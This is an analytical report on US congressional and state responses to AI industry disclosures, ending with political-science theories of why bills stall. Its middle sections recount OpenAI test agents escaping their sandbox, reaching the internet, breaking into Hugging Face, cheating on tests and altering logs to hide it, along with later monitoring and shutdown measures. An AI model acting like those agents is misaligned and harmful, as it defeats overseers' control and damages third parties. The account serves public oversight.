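The dates of the Senate steps come from Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2025), and the vote count comes from Medill. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no floor vote by 3 August, and there is no sign of one since. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the House bill, which went to two committees, Judiciary and Energy and Commerce, the same day. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* (2026) lists nothing after that.

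The Senate bill has not stalled by the twelve-month measure, because its last formal step was in May. It has also gone further than the 87 percent of bills in this Congress that have not left committee. But it will count as stalled if it has not become law when the term ends in January.

Hawley's bill also has competitors, so a Senate leader who wants to act on chatbots does not have to choose it. The House package of 29 June, the KIDS Act, includes a chatbot measure called the SAFE BOTs Act. In the Senate, John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Mullin (2026) criticized another Senate proposal, the CHATBOT Act, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved four children's safety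 bills, some of them covering chatbots (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

### The trade commission and California

On 11 September 2025, four weeks after the leak, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet, Character.AI, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do to limit children's use. Unlike Hawley's letters, the orders were compulsory from the start, but they sought information for a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

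Studies of this kind can take years. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

California moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must:

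- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct
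- report to the state each year, from July 2027, on crisis referrals

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The leak did not produce this law, because state senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025, more than six months before the Reuters article, and the state senate had passed it by June. The leak may have made the final votes in September easier. The law does not clearly forbid what Meta's rules allowed, since a chatbot can flirt with a child without showing an explicit image or telling the child to do anything explicit.

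Other states have followed. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in state legislatures. The companies have been involved in the drafting, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that they were seeking exemptions for some of their key products.

### Why this leak was easier to act on

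Anyone could read the passage on children in Meta's rules and decide whether a company should have approved it. That took very little technical knowledge and no forecast, whereas legislators who act on a warning about future risk have to accept a forecast, often one that other experts dispute. Meta could not argue about method, as it had with the Instagram surveys, so it could only argue that the passage was a mistake.

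An earlier warning from Senator Edward Markey allows a rough comparison. In 2023 he wrote to Meta that chatbots threatened young people's safety and privacy, but the warning had no internal document behind it and led to no Senate investigation. In a second letter, in September 2025, Markey said that the company had disregarded the first. The comparison is imperfect because by 2025 many more children were using chatbots and bereaved parents had begun to sue.

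Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from the platform producing it (*Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, 2025). Legislators responding to the leak could therefore also avoid part of the free-speech problem that slowed the Kids Online Safety Act, because a law about Meta's own output does not require Meta to police its users' opinions. Such a law could still face a constitutional challenge, since courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech.

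The parents' influence is harder to separate from the leak's. At the April markup Hawley spoke about Setzer's 2024 death, which had nothing to do with Meta. Garcia was already suing Character.AI, and the hearing might well have taken place without the Reuters article. But Hawley told Meta that the hearing was "a critical stage" in an investigation he had opened because of the leak. The leak probably brought the hearing forward and drew the attention of a committee with subpoena power, while the parents supplied much of the argument for a ban.

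A written policy and visible victims have not carried the GUARD Act further through Congress than the Kids Online Safety Act got at the same stage. The earlier bill won unanimous committee approval in July 2022, a little under ten months after Haugen's testimony, and then died without a floor vote. The GUARD Act won unanimous committee approval eight and a half months after the leak and has not advanced since. The stronger evidence seems to have mattered most where one company, one chair or one committee could decide alone.

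The remedy may explain more of the difference between measures. Critics feared the Kids Online Safety Act would encourage age checks. The GUARD Act, though it sounds narrow, would require them, even for adults. Civil liberties and privacy groups have criticized its language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Ambrose argues that age verification and blanket bans were already ineffective for social media. SB 243 avoids most of these problems by applying its rules for minors only when the operator knows the user's age, though that also gives operators a reason not to ask users how old they are.

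California's legislature also passed a stronger bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill could amount to a total ban on minors' use, and vetoed it the same day he signed SB 243. Congress shows a similar pattern. The chatbot measure that has passed the House is the SAFE BOTs Act, which Steptoe summarizes as a duty to tell minors that a chatbot is an AI and not a licensed professional. On that description, a chatbot that made the disclosure could still hold the romantic conversations that Meta's rules permitted.

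## What has Congress done with warnings from inside AI companies?

Since 2024, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, have warned about their employers in open letters, in sworn testimony and on social media. Members of Congress have responded with at least two Senate hearings, about ten letters and a series of bills, but none of the bills has become law. These warnings are harder for Congress to use than Meta's leaked chatbot rules because they often mix reports of what a company did with forecasts of what its technology may do.

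### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he put nearly $2 million at risk.

His public account of the decision brought together other employees with similar concerns, and on 4 June 2024 they published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The Verge listed four requests to AI companies:

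- no agreements that forbid criticism
- a verifiably anonymous way to report problems
- freedom for current and former employees to raise concerns in public
- no retaliation against whistleblowers

The letter asked companies for promises and gave legislators no particular incident to investigate. The exit agreements were a more concrete target because a senator could compare one with the law. Federal securities rules bar companies from using such agreements to stop people from reporting violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 1 July, whistleblowers complained to the commission about OpenAI's agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa cited that complaint when he wrote to OpenAI about its nondisclosure agreements.

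A separate group of senators asked OpenAI not to enforce its non-disparagement terms and to remove any other provision that could penalize employees for raising concerns. They also cited a newspaper report that the company had rushed safety tests of a new model to meet a May release date. Whistleblowers Blog reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from those terms in May, after press reports but before the senators wrote, so publicity probably did more than Congress to cause the change.

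### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal swore in four witnesses before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee whose senior Republican was Josh Hawley. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, and William Saunders had worked at the company for three years on methods for controlling AI systems. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, had pioneered model cards, short documents describing a model's uses and limits.

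Saunders made the most specific accusation. He testified that, for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigorous testing, and that the team responsible for controlling future systems no longer existed. Its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

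Toner described a gap between what AI companies' staff expected and what the public had understood. Many insiders took seriously the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human, and some thought it could be one to three years away. The companies argued that the science was too young for regulation. Toner replied that the companies, by their own account, did not know how to tell when their systems would become dangerous or how to keep them safe, and that this was a reason to act.

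The witnesses' requests overlapped a good deal. Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted a framework for AI legislation. Harris hoped it would become law, and Saunders endorsed part of it. The table compares the main requests in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) with federal law in early December 2026.

| Request | Who made it | Has a federal law met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules for developers | Toner, Saunders, Harris (through the framework) | No |
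| Testing or audits by third parties | Toner, Saunders | No, though the White House has told developers to hire auditors |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Toner, Saunders | No; the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill |
| A clear point of contact for insiders | Saunders | No |
| An independent oversight body | Saunders, Harris (through the framework) | No |
| Licenses for high-risk AI development | Harris (through the framework) | No |
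| Clear rules on who is liable for harm | Toner, Harris (through the framework) | No |
| More technical expertise in government | Toner | No new requirement, though the Commerce Department employs AI safety researchers |
| Major investment in measuring AI and making it safe | Toner | In part, through yearly funding of existing research programs |

Congress has passed a law on one harm Blumenthal raised at the hearing, sexually explicit fakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. But senators had introduced it in June 2024, three months before the insiders testified, and the law places no duties on the companies that develop the most capable models.

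More than two years after the hearing, legislators are still drafting much of what the witnesses requested. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

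The White House has moved faster than Congress by acting without it. Its AI task force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and the administration in effect already reviews models before release. A later president could drop these arrangements much more easily than a law.

### The July break-in and the House Democrats' letters

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It had lowered the models' usual safeguards for these tests. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and might have held the test answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

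OpenAI published a longer report on 26 August. Its timeline, as summarized in The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, began two months before the break-in:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | First entry on a message board that the agents had set up without permission |
| 26 May | The agents exploit a flaw to reach the internet |
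| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the message board and the internet access but does not understand their significance |
| 26 June | A second flaw gives the agents administrative access |
| 8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests on a rebuilt service, and the agents soon restore the message board |
| 10–12 July | The agents find and use credentials for Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff notice unusual activity and connect it to the break-in |

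The companies chose to make these announcements, so the announcements were not disclosures, but they gave members of Congress a documented event to use in checking what insiders said later.

The first request to OpenAI was bipartisan. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez of Illinois, asked for a briefing. They wanted to know why the company had failed to detect the activity as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

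Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters on 10 August. In one, he and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies, according to Common Dreams. The other two went to OpenAI, with 29 signatures, and to Anthropic, with 22. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Anthropic's agents had reportedly entered three other companies' systems during tests.

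The OpenAI letter contained 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, with answers due by 24 August. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published the full text. The members asked when OpenAI could have stopped the agents, whether anyone had disconnected its monitoring systems during earlier tests, and how often its models had left their permitted environment in the past year. In the sixth question, they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. They also asked OpenAI to make its logs public.

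Because Democrats were in the minority, Johnson and the Republican committee chairs would decide whether to hold hearings, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Johnson had already met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and praised the meeting while describing a "light touch framework" for AI.

#### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to its own report, a conference presentation and outside investigations, including those by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. It also said that staff must pause the activity after an automated alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and that the company was working toward systems that could shut down severe cases automatically. OpenAI did not provide the logs, according to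 The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

Casar called the reply "insufficient" on 2 September and asked for full answers by 15 September. In his view, the outside investigations could not replace the logs. The investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all the models' output, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the start of the message board in May. In the same letter, Casar (2026) listed questions OpenAI had not answered, such as how many times its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement.

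He was right that important answers were missing, but OpenAI had cooperated in part. Much of the letter's evidence, including the finding that about 700 agents took part in the attack, came from investigations that the company had allowed. The request for the logs also went further than oversight required. Logs of a real intrusion can contain passwords and details of unrepaired flaws, which gives a company a fair reason not to publish them. A company would find it harder to refuse a committee that offered to read them in private.

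Rep. Greg Casar also rejected Anthropic's reply. He said the company had not fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often its models had acted outside their authorized limits (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry.

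Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, called him "correct" and added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI. Others proposed a new committee.

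House leadership did not change its plans. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a bill about data centers. Many Democrats were already describing AI regulation as a task for 2027.

Some members also doubted the witness. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, as saying "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have learned about its decisions. He gave up his equity in the company, which suggests he was sincere, but sincerity is not evidence that his forecast is accurate. Hubinger's and Marks's agreement mainly confirms that other researchers share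 his belief.

Coxon's resignation came too late to explain why Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune started work on the bipartisan safety bill they were negotiating. In late July, well before Coxon resigned, Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Reuters that his work on the legislation was already long under way. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the talks said on 10 September that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. It may instead have hurried the senators or made them more willing to talk about the bill.

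### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

Senators opened their own inquiries in the same week. On 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about new evidence that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked public websites to coordinate their activity. He was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing, and that its newest model was harder to audit and more prone to deception. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and used the recent warnings about human extinction to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

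A Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. The subcommittee's official subjects are disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. The hearing also took place a day before Hawley's deadline for the company's written answers, so the senators could not count on having them.

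Five witnesses testified under oath, and none of them worked for an AI developer at the time. Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the most detailed account of the break-in. He said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the shared board. They had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

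Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement two years earlier, was the only former employee of the company on the panel. He described a future in which companies leave AI systems in charge of building their successors. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that developers could build fully automated AI researchers within two years. He asked for independent evaluations throughout development, including evaluations of models used only inside a company.

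The senators disagreed about what to do. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley planned a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Blumenthal asked for support for another bill he and Hawley had sponsored, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI.

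Hawley's position was unusual in his party. The day before the hearing, President Trump and Johnson had met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that most Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump's position.

The hearing only partly met the House Democrats' request. They had wanted chief executives to answer questions under oath, and there is no sign that the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic has done so since the break-in. Executives do appear when committees press hard enough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before lawmakers at a series of hearings in the first week of December.

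### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, within days of the Senate hearing. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in METR's investigation of the break-in, which was also the subject of the congressional inquiries, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

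OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not because of their safety concerns. It reportedly fired them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

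The researchers called these reasons pretexts. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they alleged OpenAI had punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside experts. They denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source of a leak to the news site The Information. They said they had followed the working norms of the time and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

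The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A company can treat information as sensitive even if it is not formally confidential, and an employee can mishandle information without sending it to an outsider. Managers may also have tolerated informal contact with outside researchers and then changed their minds. Judging between the accounts requires knowing what OpenAI's written rules were at the time and whether it enforced them against other employees. The use of disappearing messages fits either account, since people use them both to hide misconduct and for ordinary privacy. Their deletion may also have destroyed the evidence needed to settle the matter.

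#### The letter of 29 October

Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October about the three fired safety researchers, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

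The members also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to extend its pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

The letter also cited a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees. Months before the break-in, they had reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

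This bears on the sixth question in the August letter, about earlier warnings. OpenAI's reply had not mentioned any, and Casar did not list the question among the main gaps when he wrote back on 2 September. He had little reason to suspect that the reply had left anything out until he had an account from inside the company, which let him identify a specific omission and ask about it.

OpenAI said the same day that it had replayed the incident through its new monitoring systems, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This is useful evidence that its monitoring has improved, though catching a known incident is easier than catching a new one. It also suggests that better monitoring could have stopped the attack, which is close to what the two employees had reportedly argued.

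Neither OpenAI nor Casar's office appears to have published a reply to the October letter by early December, though the company may have answered privately. OpenAI risks little by missing a minority member's deadline, but Democrats will control Congress from January, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) noted. Their committee chairs will then be able to subpoena answers to the same questions.

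### What a legislator can check

Past conduct usually leaves records that can help legislators check a claim about it, but they can at most test the reasoning behind a forecast. Several of the insiders made both kinds of claim, and a doubtful forecast is not a good reason to ignore a specific accusation from the same person.

| Claim | What could test it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws left OpenAI's models open to theft by its staff | Security reports and access records from Saunders's time there | His sworn testimony |
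| Two employees warned executives about monitoring | Their messages and the executives' replies | A press report that the October letter cites |
| OpenAI resumed tests after staff had noticed unauthorized activity | Internal incident reports and the decision to restart on 8 July | OpenAI's own report, which confirms the sequence |
| Three researchers mishandled sensitive information | The company's rules, surviving messages and testimony from Greenblatt | Conflicting statements from the two sides |
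| AI developers believe their technology could kill everyone | Sworn testimony or a confidential staff survey | Statements by Coxon, Hubinger and Marks |
| AI could in fact kill everyone within a few years | No record can settle it, though tests can examine some of the assumptions | Evidence about current models and disagreement among experts |

The July restart is the best-supported item because OpenAI confirmed it against its own interest. Without needing a new theory of AI risk, a committee could ask who approved the restart, what that person knew about the events of May, and whether the two employees' warnings had reached them. If the warnings were vague or concerned a different set of tests, the company's position would improve considerably.

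The evidence about the dismissals is much weaker on both sides. A legislator should not assume that the three were whistleblowers because they worked on safety, or that they broke the rules because their employer says so. The subcommittee could question Greenblatt without OpenAI's cooperation and ask OpenAI for examples of similar contacts it had allowed.

The most practical way to assess a forecast is to break it into steps and see which ones current evidence can address. The argument that AI might escape human control depends on, among other things, models pursuing goals their developers did not intend and hiding what they are doing. METR's findings support both assumptions in a limited form, since the agents cheated on their tests and tried to alter the logs. The findings do not establish that a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it, or that it would want to kill anyone.

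In 2024, Saunders told senators that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm through autonomous cyberattacks, and that future systems might hide their misbehavior. Less than two years later, his former employer's agents attacked another company and tried to conceal what they had done. The damage was far from catastrophic and the agents were not AGI, so the incident does not confirm his whole prediction, but it gives legislators more reason than they had in 2024 to take the mechanism he described seriously. He also thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, a period that ends in September 2027.

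## Why does attention to a disclosure fade before a bill moves?

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). LaCasse reported that people close to the talks between Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune called the senators' bill the only realistic chance of an AI safety law before the November election. Congress passed none of these bills before the election.

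Political scientists have studied this pattern for more than fifty years. Some of their explanations concern attention, which is limited and shifts to other issues. Others concern the few people who decide what comes to a vote, and these explanations fit the disclosures since 2021 better.

### How problems reach the agenda and leave it

The economist Anthony Downs thought that the public loses interest in most domestic problems before anyone solves them. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a cycle of five stages:

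1. A bad condition exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who also feel confident that the country can fix the problem quickly.
3. People realize what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue arrives.
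5. The problem stays in limbo, with occasional revivals, though programs created during the alarm usually survive.

On this account, a disclosure starts the second stage, and Congress has to act before people begin to weigh the drawbacks of acting. The Kids Online Safety Act partly fits this pattern. Senators promised action at Frances Haugen's hearing in 2021, and critics then pointed to drawbacks such as age checks for adults. But interest lasted longer than the account predicts, since bereaved parents were still rallying at the Capitol in 2026.

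Downs offered no measurements, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which came at the height of public concern or just after it. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before. A short burst of attention can therefore have lasting effects if the government sets up an organization during that time. The data cannot show how often attention fades before the government creates anything, which is the more common problem with disclosures.

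John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people working on federal health and transportation policy. It describes three "streams" that develop mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before there is demand for them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three come together in a brief "policy window".

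A disclosure acts mainly on the problem stream, because it does not draft a bill or change who holds power. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that a disclosure will lead to law only if a workable proposal already exists and the politics are favorable. A policy window can close when a crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single proposal emerges, according to a Commons Library summary. The lack of a single proposal was a risk for AI legislation in December 2026, when three serious bills were competing.

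Later scholars separated getting attention from getting a decision. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews a model in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a "decision window" determines whether it is adopted. Vetoes and party numbers matter mostly in the decision window. Most of the bills that followed the technology disclosures got through the agenda window but stopped at the decision window.

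Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to know why a policy can stay the same for decades and then change within a few years. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the outline for their 1993 book, sets out a study of eight issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. An industry and its allies in government can build what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, controlling both how people understand a subject and which institution makes decisions about it. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be almost free. Two decades later they thought it was dangerous, and the industry lost its friendly arrangements in Washington.

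Their theory predicts that most disclosures will change little, because pressure from one side provokes pressure from the other. A few will set off rapid change, often after opponents take the issue to a different institution. The theory is much less helpful for predicting which ones.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that push a problem up the agenda. A community of scientists and engineers was ready to press for better earthquake preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group and led to less change. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. In Birkland's later work, as Signé summarizes it, an event's effect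 also depends on how clear its causes and harms are.

A leaked document is a weak focusing event by these standards because it reveals existing harm without causing new, visible damage. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to meeting them because it was sudden and had a named victim, but the damage was small.

The subject of the attention may also matter. Schiff (2024), another study in Signé's review, found that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress, but only when people were discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics. If that still holds, an insider's warning about safety will move Congress less than a rise in electricity bills. Schiff's data predate 2026, when a single resignation prompted dozens of members to call for action.

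### Preventing a vote

These theories mostly treat a vote as the result of enough people caring. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins explain why a vote may not follow. They compare the majority party in the House to a cartel whose members give party leaders and committee chairs the power to keep bills off the floor if the bills would divide the party or pass over its objections. Cox and McCubbins call this negative agenda control, the power to prevent a vote rather than win one. Avoiding a vote spares both leaders and members from taking a position.

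Their main evidence is how often each party gets "rolled", meaning that a bill passes although most of the party's members voted against it. In House votes going back to the 1870s, this rarely happened to the majority party and often happened to the minority. Keith Krehbiel, whose *Pivotal Politics* (1998) attributes gridlock to the filibuster and the veto, has questioned such evidence. A majority whose members agree with one another would also seldom lose, even if its leaders blocked nothing.

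The Kids Online Safety Act helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. It passed the Senate in July 2024 with 91 votes, far more than it needed, and President Biden had said he would sign it. Nobody can be sure how the House would have voted, but the bill had cleared Krehbiel's obstacles and still died without a House vote.

The Epstein files are a clearer example from outside AI. For months in 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson declined to schedule a bill to release the government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, joined Democrats in a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote if 218 members, a majority of the House, sign it. The House then passed the bill 427–1. That margin exaggerates the earlier support, because President Trump dropped his opposition two days before the vote, but 218 members had already signed the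 petition by then.

The minority party has few tools of its own. Its members can write to companies, as House Democrats did to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. They can hold unofficial forums, and when a chair schedules a hearing, House rules let them ask for a day with witnesses of their choice. But they cannot normally compel anyone to testify, because a subpoena requires the chair or a majority of the committee.

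*Negative Agenda Control in the Senate and House* (Gailmard and Jenkins, 2007) found that the Senate majority is about as good as the House majority at keeping bills it dislikes from passing, even though Senate rules give individual members much more power. The filibuster also lets the Senate minority block bills, so an AI bill can fail there if either party objects, while in the House usually only the majority's objection matters.

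### What hearings accomplish

The most common official response to a disclosure is a hearing, and many hearings are not about a bill. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, studied such hearings on several issues over several decades. Committee chairs used them to claim jurisdiction over subjects that belonged to other committees, and tended to invite witnesses from one side. Some of these hearings led to legislation because the rival committee acted to protect its jurisdiction.

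That mechanism was weak at best after Haugen's disclosures. Later witnesses testified before the Judiciary Committee, but their testimony did not visibly speed up the Commerce Committee's vote on the latest version of the Kids Online Safety Act.

Hearings on bills have also become a smaller part of committees' work, according to Jonathan Lewallen's *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress* (2020). He connects the change to party leaders' growing control of the agenda. If leaders decide which bills advance, a committee has less reason to spend time on legislation and more reason to investigate or publicize issues.

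In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Ju Yeon Park measured how much House members grandstand at hearings, meaning that they send a political message instead of seeking information. She had people recruited online judge a sample of statements from nearly 13,000 hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2016, then used a computer model trained on their judgments to score the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had less power to legislate. This was especially true of minority members when the other party held both Congress and the White House, as Democrats experienced in 2025 and 2026.

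In a second study, *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Park found that members who grandstanded more won a larger share of the vote at the next election. Political action committees, which give money to campaigns, did not reward grandstanding. The voters' response gives members a reason to hold a dramatic hearing even if they expect no law to follow. The data are observational, so grandstanding members may differ from their colleagues in other ways that help them win.

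Hearings can still be useful. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, analyzed more than 3,500 investigative hearings over five decades and found that more investigation lowered the president's approval rating. A company worried about its reputation or share price might respond to similar pressure, though the study did not cover companies. Nobody seems to have tested whether an insider's testimony makes a law more likely.

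### Enron and tobacco

Congress passed a law within eight months of the collapse of Enron, an energy trading company. Federal regulation of tobacco came fifteen years after tobacco executives testified and company documents leaked in 1994.

| | Enron | Tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | Bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Chief executives' testimony, 14 April 1994 |
| First major floor vote | House passes a bill, 24 April 2002 (under 5 months) | Senate fails to end debate, 17 June 1998 (over 4 years) |
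| President signs a law | 30 July 2002 (8 months) | 22 June 2009 (15 years) |

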